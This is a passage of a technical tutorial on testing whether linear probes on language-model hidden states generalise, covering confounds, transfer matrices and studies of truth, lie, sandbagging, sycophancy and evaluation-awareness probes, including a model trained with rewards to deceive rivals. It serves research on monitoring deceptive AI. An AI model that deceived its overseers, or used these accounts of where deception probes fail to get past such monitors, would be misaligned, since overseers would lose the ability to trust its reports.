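The cells of a transfer matrix are not independent, because each dataset affects a whole row and column. Removing each dataset's row and column in turn and recomputing the mean shows how much the mean depends on that dataset. In the invented 3×3 matrix, the mean is 0.60 with all three datasets, 0.54 without A, 0.38 without B and 0.89 without C.

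### Choosing targets before seeing the results

Researchers who choose targets after seeing the scores may keep those where the probe did well, even without meaning to. Garg advises stating the label, the information available to the floor and the full input before looking at any probe scores. Researchers can also fix the list of targets at that point and describe the texts on which the probe is supposed to work.

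**Vary one thing at a time.** Topic, format, source and label-maker (the person, rule or classifier that assigns the labels) should each change separately in at least one target. For a probe trained on role-play lies about capital cities, the targets could be:

| What changes | Target dataset |
|---|---|
| Topic | Role-play lies about chemistry, with the same prompts |
| Format | Bluff-game lies about the same capital cities |
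| Source | Role-play lies about capital cities from another question collection |
| Label-maker | The same responses, labelled by people instead of by automatic comparison with an answer key |

The list should also include a target on which all four change, since this is closer to how people would use the probe. A probe that passes the four separate tests may still fail the combined one, because the changes may interact.

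A transfer floor needs only texts and labels, so researchers can calculate it before training any probe. They can then use a cutoff chosen in advance to set aside target datasets where wording alone predicts almost every label. Doing this after seeing the probe scores would make it easy to discard inconvenient results.

A dataset of city locations and its negated version are useful for testing whether a probe can handle "not". But they share every city-country pair, so they should count as one group when estimating uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a similar approach for coding benchmarks, which is to resample whole software repositories because tasks from the same repository tend to be hard or easy together. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across groups, a standard error of 0.05 requires 25 groups.

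It helps to report the worst cell as well as the mean, because a mean can hide a reversal like the one Ying and colleagues found. But the worst cell depends on which datasets are included, since adding more can lower the minimum but never raise it. Its measured score also tends to be lower than its true score. If 20 cells all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest measured score will be about 0.74 on average. Retesting the worst cell on fresh examples from the same dataset shows how much of the low score was due to chance.

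## Test sets in which the confound no longer predicts the label

A target dataset can reveal that a probe relies on a confound only if the confound predicts the label less well there than in the training dataset. If the same confound predicts the label in every dataset, the probe can score well in every cell of the transfer matrix and in every LODO fold. This may explain Nyoma's perfect transfer scores, since a fiction-game prompt preceded every lie in all three domains.

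Some labels and confounds are correlated in almost every dataset. Negative reviews contain "not" more often than positive ones, whether they are about kettles or films. Language models tend to have higher confidence in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, in arithmetic as well as in film trivia. Another dataset collected in the same way will have the same correlation, so researchers have to find or write examples that go against it.

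### Filling the four cells

The researcher first names the confound, such as negation in product reviews, and gives every text a second label for it. Each text then falls into one of four cells:

| | Contains a negation | No negation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative review | Agree | Conflict |
| Positive review | Conflict | Agree |

Let the agreement rate ρ be the share of texts in the agreeing cells, and assume it is the same for positive and negative reviews. If a probe's accuracy is $a$ on agreeing texts and $c$ on conflicting ones, its overall accuracy is

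$$\text{accuracy}(\rho) = \rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,c$$

For example, a probe may be right on all agreeing texts and on 60% of conflicting ones:

| Agreement rate | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 | 0.60 |

All three rows use the same probe. Negation carries no information about the label at ρ = 0.5 and always predicts the wrong label at ρ = 0.

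The researcher can produce all three rows from one test set by reweighting the cells. Suppose 1,000 reviews include 450 in each agreeing cell and 50 in each conflicting cell. Weighting each agreeing review by 5/9 and each conflicting review by 5 makes all four cells count equally. But the 60% still comes from only 100 conflicting reviews, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and narrowing it requires more conflicting reviews.

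Devbunova filled the cells this way for probes that supposedly detect tests, crossing a prompt's purpose (test or ordinary use) with its format (benchmark or casual). The benchmark-style user prompts mentioned earlier fill one conflicting cell. For the other, Devbunova used opening turns from a dialogue dataset as casual-looking tests. These turns come from a different source than the other prompts, so filling a cell can introduce a new confound. According to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), training on data in which format and purpose were uncorrelated did recover a genuine signal of purpose.

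### What AUROC can miss

Conflicting texts affect AUROC even less than they affect accuracy. AUROC is computed over pairs of texts, and the chance that both texts in a pair come from conflicting cells is $(1-\rho)^2$, or 1% at ρ = 0.9. The city-size probe from the first section ranks all of these pairs wrongly and no others, so its AUROC is still 0.99 at ρ = 0.9.

A weaker reliance on the confound may not affect AUROC at all, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with two scores. Let $T$ be the label and $N$ the confound, each 0 or 1, and compare

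$$s_1 = T \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With α = 0.5, positive texts have an $s_2$ of 1 or 1.5, and negative texts have an $s_2$ of 0 or 0.5. Every positive text scores above every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1 at any agreement rate. But adding the confound to a text raises $s_2$ by half the average difference between the two classes.

Klein therefore uses three further measures:

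- The conflict score is the AUROC for the label on the two conflicting cells alone.
- Leakage measures how well the score predicts the confound among texts with the same label. It runs from 0 to 0.5:

$$\text{Leak} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}} \big|\,\text{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - 0.5\,\big|$$

- Counterfactual sensitivity is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the confound, divided by the average difference in score between the two classes at ρ = 0.5. The change counts as positive if adding the confound raises the score, for a confound that goes with the positive class in training. A value of 1 means that the edit moves the score as far as a change of label would.

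Here are the results for four scores without noise. The third, $T + 3N$, corresponds to the city-size probe.

| Score | AUROC at ρ = 0.9 | Conflict score | Leakage | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| $T + 0.5N$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $T + 3N$ | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 3 |
| $-N$ | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.5 | Undefined |

The conflict score misses the weak reliance in the second row. Leakage detects it but doesn't distinguish it from the much stronger reliance in the third row. Counterfactual sensitivity recovers α exactly, but it requires edited texts.

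### Reviews, biographies and comments

Klein applied these measures to probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. Each setting had 70 linear probes, which differed in layer, fitting method and strength of regularization. Klein trained them on samples of 2,000 texts with agreement rates of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

The restaurant reviews come from CEBaB, a dataset in which people had already rewritten reviews to change one aspect, such as the food. For BiasBios, a set of professional biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. It also edited Amazon reviews, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails" or "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two language models, including the one that wrote these edits, then checked whether the label had stayed the same. Klein used only edits that both accepted.

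The table covers all probes on Qwen with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best. The AUROC columns use test data with the same agreement rate as the training data.

| Label | Confound | Best AUROC, ρ = 0.9 | Sensitivity, ρ = 0.9 | Best AUROC, ρ = 0.5 | Sensitivity, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service (CEBaB) | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.924 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Surgeon or nurse (BiasBios) | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.995 | −0.04 to 0.05 |
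| Negative review (Amazon) | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.981 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Negative review (Amazon) | First person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.986 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Toxic comment (Civil Comments) | Mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people | 0.932 | 0.24 to 0.45 | 0.829 | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Probes with similar AUROC can differ greatly in how much they rely on the confound. On BiasBios, 65 of the 70 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, but changing the gender in a biography moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Probes with higher AUROC weren't reliably less sensitive to the confound. Among competitive probes trained at ρ = 0.9, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the four main settings.

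Training at ρ = 0.5 removed most of the systematic effect. Results on the Amazon reviews suggest that a confound's correlation with the label in the training sample matters more than its correlation in natural text. In natural reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. When Klein made both confounds agree with the label 90% of the time in training, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

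Decorrelated training helped less on CEBaB. On Qwen, the median probe had a sensitivity of only 0.07 because increases and decreases in its score mostly cancelled out. Food edits still changed the score by an average of 0.25 of the class gap, regardless of sign. Klein found that the model represents opinions of food and service along similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, so balanced training data may not fully separate them.

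Labels for the confound can also help researchers choose a probe when the confound and the label are correlated in the training data. On CEBaB, picking the Qwen probe with the highest conflict score on development data, instead of the highest AUROC, lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and AUROC by 0.012. Klein also trained probes after removing the direction that separates the confound within each class. Adding these probes to the candidates lowered sensitivity to 0.34, with a 0.007 drop in AUROC.

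For Civil Comments, the conflict scores on Qwen at ρ = 0.9 were between 0.35 and 0.41, meaning the toxicity probes tended to rank harmless comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mention neither group. The sensitivity figures are less reliable because, unlike the conflict scores, they require editing comments to swap the group mentioned, and the two judges accepted only 13% of the swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. For example, replacing "gay couple" in a comment about a baker's discrimination changes the claim as well as the group. Klein therefore reports this setting only in an appendix.

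### Probable text

Models usually assign more probability to true statements than to false ones, so a truth probe might detect only whether a text is probable. The correlations that Marks and Tegmark measured between truth and a statement's log probability under LLaMA-2-70B are even stronger for Spanish translations than for the city statements mentioned earlier:

| | Plain statements | Statements with "not" |
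|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because "France" remains the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

To test how a pure probability probe would do, they built a dataset called "likely" from 10,000 texts that aren't factual statements. LLaMA-13B generated passages of up to 100 tokens, and the final token was either its most probable choice or its 100th most probable. Probes trained to tell these apart did well on plain translations but scored below chance on other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. A truth probe that does well on both plain and negated statements therefore can't be relying on probability alone, though it could still rely on it a little, like the score $T + 0.5N$.

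Their experiments on the model's output don't rule this out. When they added the difference-in-means direction from the "likely" dataset to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states, its effect on the model's verdicts about false statements was 0.70, close to the 0.71 for the direction from "larger than" statements. But the test statements were plain Spanish translations, for which truth and probability almost coincide. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would show whether the "likely" direction makes the model treat a statement as true or only as probable.

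Probability can again confound a truth probe when researchers apply it to new material. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied probes trained on plain facts to falsehoods that people of a past era believed. They warn that on these falsehoods the probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

### Answers that the model believes

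Probes for the correctness of a model's own answers have a different confound, the model's opinion of those answers. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated this opinion from correctness in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and each model answered each question eight times. Lu took one correct and one wrong answer to each question, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept only confident judgements. The conflicting cells contain correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

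Lu trained difference-in-means probes on correctness in one subject and tested them on conflicting answers in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with AUROCs for correctness of 0.13 to 0.43. Balancing the model's opinion in the training data didn't fix this, and the resulting correctness directions scored 0.17 to 0.44 on the other subject. Directions fitted to the model's opinion predicted that opinion in the other subject, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93.

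These results support the earlier suggestion that probes on a model's own answers may detect uncertainty. They also show that good transfer from mathematics to film trivia would not establish that a probe detects correctness. However, a better probe may not exist, because when a model is confident in a wrong answer, its hidden states may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. Lu selected questions that the model answered both correctly and incorrectly, so the study doesn't show how common these conflicts are in ordinary use.

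### Lies told in character

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 personas who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. Three models answered 1,486 questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant. One question was whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant says. By this definition, a probe that follows the character's beliefs is wrong, even if it reads them correctly.

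At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone predicted the label. To remove this confound, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona prompt. This creates a new conflict, because the shared prompt makes the truthful answer less probable and out of character.

Three smaller tests reverse one confound each:

- For likelihood, the model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more probable than the right one.
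- For persona belief, the prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The second row is the first probe adapted to chat, the last row is a new probe, and the other rows are earlier probes.

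| Probe trained on | Own prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
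| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Statements and forced wrong answers (new) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

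Most of the earlier probes score well in the first column, but several drop sharply when both answers follow the same persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.90 to 0.33. It scores 0.99 when both answers follow the assistant prompt, so the drop doesn't come merely from pasting in an answer written under a different prompt.

Compliance was the most damaging confound. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.40 on the compliance test, so they tended to rate obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. On the likelihood test, probes trained on plain facts and their negations scored at least 0.98. That agrees with Marks and Tegmark's evidence, although the original version of this probe scored only 0.59 on Gemma 4 31B.

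### Training on conflicting examples

The new probe differs from the chat-format probe mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added yes/no questions about chemical symbols with an instruction to answer wrongly, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. Here the true answer is both disobedient and improbable. Adding these questions raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.98 under the shared persona prompt and from 0.11 to 1.00 on compliance. A version that used only cities and translations did about as well, so the extra topic doesn't explain the gain.

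The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, since the training data targeted that confound. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no personas. On the two Gemma models, the new probe averaged between 0.90 and 0.99 across personas, but scored only 0.69 for the wizard on Gemma 3 27B under the shared prompt.

Jayabahu studied training data in which the label and the confound never conflict. In a game, a model knows a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally cases could be detecting either. With a rival they are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

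Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. A probe trained on examples with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on examples with rivals, and so 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both groups reached 1.000 for the true bit. It also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole gain. But the result shows that a truth probe can score near 0 while the truth is still decodable. Training on both groups requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have.

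### Unnamed confounds, imperfect edits and reversed labels

A four-cell test covers only the confound the researcher named. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests, but only 0.17 under the shared persona prompt. Some other confound probably causes that reversal. Wording-only floors can reveal cues nobody named, but only those in the text the classifier reads. Testing many named confounds at once quickly becomes impractical, since a label and five binary confounds make 64 cells.

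Edits that should change only the confound can change other things too. Two other language models read a sample of Klein's accepted negation edits. One judged that 12% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text, and the other judged that 22% had. For example, replacing "not good" with "bad" makes a review more negative. Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms as a placebo, and the median change in score was 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. This suggests that editing itself has little effect, but the placebo edits to CEBaB were smaller than the human rewrites.

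A probe that reads the confound backwards, as the score $-N$ does, scores high on a test set at ρ = 0. The probe trained on "Are you being deceptive?" may be an example. It scored 0.96 on compliance, where every other earlier probe failed, but 0.20 on the personas with their own prompts and 0.00 on persona belief. Reversed probes also score high on the expectation-inverted lying dataset. Testing on the agreeing cells as well exposes such a probe, since the score $-N$ gets every agreeing pair wrong.

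## Finding out why a probe failed to transfer

Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.98 on its own dataset and 0.60 on a target dataset. The label may be hard to decode on the target, the probe may rely on a shortcut, or the model may represent the label differently in the two datasets. A few checks help to tell these causes apart. They all need labelled target examples, and those that take the least work come first.

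| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the target | It also does badly | There may be little to transfer |
| Compare AUROC with accuracy | Only accuracy is low | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| Compare AUROC with 0.5 and with random directions | It is far below both | A feature's correlation with the label has reversed |
| Train one probe on both datasets | It does well on both | One direction fits both, but it may combine two shortcuts |
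| Test that joint probe on a third dataset | It does well there too | The datasets probably share a direction, unless wording explains the score |

### Can any probe decode the label on the target?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on TruthfulQA to separate correct from wrong answers and tested them on four other question datasets. On GPT-2, the transferred probe scored 0.48 on CommonsenseQA, but even a probe trained on CommonsenseQA scored only 0.55, so there was little signal to find. On HaluEval, the transferred probe scored 0.27 and a probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.98, so the hidden states did contain the label, but the transferred probe had the wrong direction for it.

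The training dataset needs the same check. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before each statement, a probe trained on their hardest arithmetic statements scored only 0.59 on unseen statements of the same kind. That probe had learned too little to be expected to work on city facts.

A probe trained on the target dataset can also score high by using a shortcut. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examines probes meant to detect when a supplied text contradicts what the model has memorized. Probes trained on the target claims scored 0.96 to 0.98. But they scored 1.00 on a control comparison in which only the version of the text differed, so the high target score is weak evidence that the hidden states represent the conflict.

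### Threshold or direction?

If AUROC is high and accuracy is low, refitting the threshold on some target labels should repair most of the damage. A rough formula gives the accuracy to expect. Suppose the classes are equally large, and their scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let $d$ be the gap between the class means, measured in standard deviations, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

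$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 can reach an accuracy of about 88% with the best threshold. If its measured accuracy is 60%, the threshold is badly placed, but if it is 86%, a new threshold will barely help.

Sometimes both the threshold and the direction fail. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes five probes for harmful requests with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At the old thresholds, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests, which suggests a threshold problem. Refitting the threshold on other matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%. By the formula above, the lowest possible error rates for these AUROCs are about 22% to 35%, so the new thresholds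 did about as well as any could.

### When AUROC is far below 0.5

The most likely cause of an AUROC of 0.2 is a feature that correlates with the positive class in the training dataset and with the negative class in the target. For example, a statement's probability can correlate with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in statements containing "not".

Random directions can also score this low. If two classes of text differ in many ways, almost any direction separates them to some extent, and which class scores higher is a matter of chance. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, a transferred probe scored 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Both scores were within the range for random directions, so they are not evidence that a particular feature had reversed.

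Confirming that a feature's correlation with the label has reversed requires identifying the feature and testing the probe on texts that differ in little else. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) does this for detectors of machine-written text, which are not probes on hidden states. The researchers identified a feature whose correlation with machine authorship reverses in personalized writing, then built test sets of texts that differ in that feature but not in meaning or domain. All but one of the detectors scored above 0.5 on these sets and got worse on personalized text. The exception, which uses entropy, scored below 0.5 and improved on personalized text.

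Deleting a suspected shortcut and retraining is a weaker test because other features can replace the shortcut, as seems to have happened when Fomin removed 14 shortcuts. A classifier that identifies the source dataset is no substitute either, because it can show only that a shortcut is available.

An AUROC near 0.5 can also hide a reversal. If the probe ranks one half of the target dataset correctly and the other half backwards, the two results can cancel out. Scoring the halves separately, for example statements with and without "not", would reveal this.

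### Joint training needs a third dataset

A probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a common direction for the label. Two hypothetical models show why, and also why a successful joint probe isn't enough to establish that such a direction exists.

The first model, from the city-size example, represents truth the same way in every dataset. True statements name large cities in dataset A and small towns in dataset B, and city size is unrelated to truth in dataset C. Training on equal parts of A and B removes the correlation between city size and truth, so the probe can't use size as a shortcut.

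The second model has no common truth feature. A and B each have their own shortcut, which matches the label in that dataset and is absent elsewhere. A joint probe adds the two shortcuts.

| AUROC | Shared truth feature | Two separate shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, tested on B | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Trained on A and B, tested on A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained on A and B, tested on C | 1.00 | 0.50 |

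Only dataset C shows whether the joint probe found something general. C must not contain the shortcuts from A or B, or the second model would score well on it too.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their truth and lying datasets and interpret its success as evidence for a domain-general truth direction. But every dataset they tested it on was also in its training data. Each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, so the probe could have succeeded by adding up separate directions for different domains. They themselves suggest that general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones".

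Cho and colleagues tested joint probes on left-out datasets. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three targets: SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (claims to verify).

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained jointly, without the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

For the three larger models, a sum of unrelated shortcuts is an unlikely explanation. Some of the gain could still come from similar datasets, since SciQ and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice and the training data for one can include the other. Hard labels explain only part of GPT-2's failure, because a probe trained on FEVER reached 0.84 there.

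A probe's success on a third dataset also needs to be compared with that of a classifier that uses only the wording. Sadhu and colleagues trained a joint direction on all but one of their 11 compliance and safety datasets and tested it on the one left out. Across the held-out datasets, it averaged 0.728, the same as a text classifier based on word frequencies, but the two differed widely on individual datasets. On OmniCompliance, the joint direction scored 0.783 and the text classifier 0.523, so the direction detected something beyond the word cues the classifier used. On TRIDENT-law, the direction scored 0.549 and the text classifier 0.865.

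The choice of prompts and tokens can matter as much as the choice of datasets. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) disputes that poor transfer between truth and sycophancy probes implies separate mechanisms. In Pandey's training data, a user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, always in the same template. Probes trained to detect the wrong answers scored 0.83 to 0.85 on true and false statements in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

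Pandey suggests that earlier probes overfitted to features of one task. But Pandey's own probes were ordinary logistic regressions on full hidden states, so the difference in data is a more likely explanation. Pandey also applied the probes to the prompt, before the model answers, and the training data include cases where the model goes on to correct the user. The results support a shared signal for false claims, but they don't show that a truth probe would detect a model giving in to a user, which is what Ying and colleagues tested.

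### Removing general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions by removing them in turn. They trained a probe on all domains, took its direction $u$ (scaled to length 1), and deleted that component from every hidden state:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. The first direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical truth to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next few also worked across domains. They removed these, then the directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on single domains. Most of the resulting directions remained accurate on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

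Each dataset therefore contains information about its label that doesn't carry over to the others. This could be a specific kind of truth, as Ying and colleagues propose, but a shortcut found in only one dataset would produce the same pattern. The general directions have the same weakness as the joint probe, because they come from training on every domain. It would be more informative to repeat the first stage without one domain and then test the directions on that domain.

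In another experiment, they used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly decodable information about a label while changing the hidden states as little as possible. After they erased one type of truth, probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data. These probes had transferred well among all five truth types before the erasure, but now they transferred to some domains and failed on others. This is good evidence that no single direction accounts for all the transfer, and it suggests that different groups of domains share different directions.

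Ying and colleagues also added each direction in turn to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B while the model processed a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log-probability advantage of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that the general direction is a sum that is useful to a classifier, not a feature the model itself uses.

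### Comparing two probes on the target data

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. This treats all directions in the hidden state as equally important, even those along which the data barely vary. The Mahalanobis cosine weights them by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the target's hidden states:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

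This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores. If $s_A = w_A \cdot h + b_A$ and $s_B = w_B \cdot h + b_B$, the biases drop out of the covariance, and

$$\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B) = w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B, \qquad \text{Var}(s_A) = w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the formula above.

For example, let hidden states have two uncorrelated components with variances of 9 and 1, and take the probes $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (1, -1)$. The probes are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Mahalanobis cosine is $(9 - 1)/(\sqrt{10}\sqrt{10}) = 0.8$, because both probes' scores depend mostly on the first component.

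For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues compared the transferred probe with a probe trained on the target. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes predicted the transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, while the ordinary cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.56. The ordinary cosine was close to 0 for most pairs, even for definitional and empirical truth, where the transfer AUROC was 0.99. So the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found between question-answering tasks are weaker evidence of separate truth directions than they seem.

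Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the fit is so close. If the target-trained probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a copy of the label. The Mahalanobis cosine is then almost the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the label. With balanced classes and normally distributed scores, this correlation depends only on the gap $d$ from the threshold formulas:

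$$\cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{4 + d^2}}$$

| Gap $d$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

These points lie close to a straight line. The linear fit had an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in tests on three models and 24 datasets, which also covered gender and standard language tasks. $R^2$ fell to 0.79 when Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used a difference-in-means probe as the reference, and the fit was also weaker in simulations with unbalanced classes.

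The Mahalanobis cosine helps explain a transfer result, since it shows whether two probes that look different rank the target examples differently. It can't forecast transfer to an unlabelled dataset, because training the reference probe takes target labels, and anyone who has those labels can compute the AUROC directly.

A related comparison, which needs no labels, is to correlate the scores that two probes trained on different datasets give on the target. If the scores are nearly uncorrelated, the probes can't both be accurate there. A high correlation is less informative, because both probes could rely on the same shortcut.

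### Which directions carry over

If a probe fails because it gives too much weight to features of its training dataset, restricting the features it can use should help. Yoo and Skapars tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They computed the top 100 principal components of the hidden states for role-playing responses, which are the 100 perpendicular directions along which those states vary most. They then trained deception probes on selected components, still using only role-playing data to set the weights.

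| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row is the oracle result mentioned earlier, the best that Yoo and Skapars achieved with role-playing weights. It needed only about 15 components. For the second row, a language model read the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well that contrast would generalize. The 19 components with the best ratings closed 78% of the gap to the oracle on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. The full probe already scored 0.874 on a third target, which left little room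 for improvement.

The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full hidden state. The role-playing data therefore contained directions that transfer, but the probe relied mostly on other directions. The sandbagging result is harder to interpret because the question's source nearly determines the label in that dataset. A search guided by target labels may have picked components that track the source instead of deception.

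In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) chose directions without looking at the training dataset. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions as different characters, such as a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and averaged the hidden states for each character. The first principal component of these averages separated deceptive characters from honest ones. They did the same for sycophantic characters and their opposites. Probes that used only the top three components transferred better between most pairs of five deception datasets and most pairs of five sycophancy datasets. Some scores fell when probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, as one would expect if they had lost access to shortcuts.

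The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred worst, particularly between two clusters of sycophancy datasets. Part of this may be chance, since a score that is low by chance tends to rise in a second test. The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples, an AUROC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.18.

The evidence for improving a probe with varied training data is currently stronger than the evidence for doing so by choosing components, because joint training has raised scores on left-out datasets in several models. Yoo and Skapars trained on a single dataset, so their results don't show whether choosing components still helps with varied training data.
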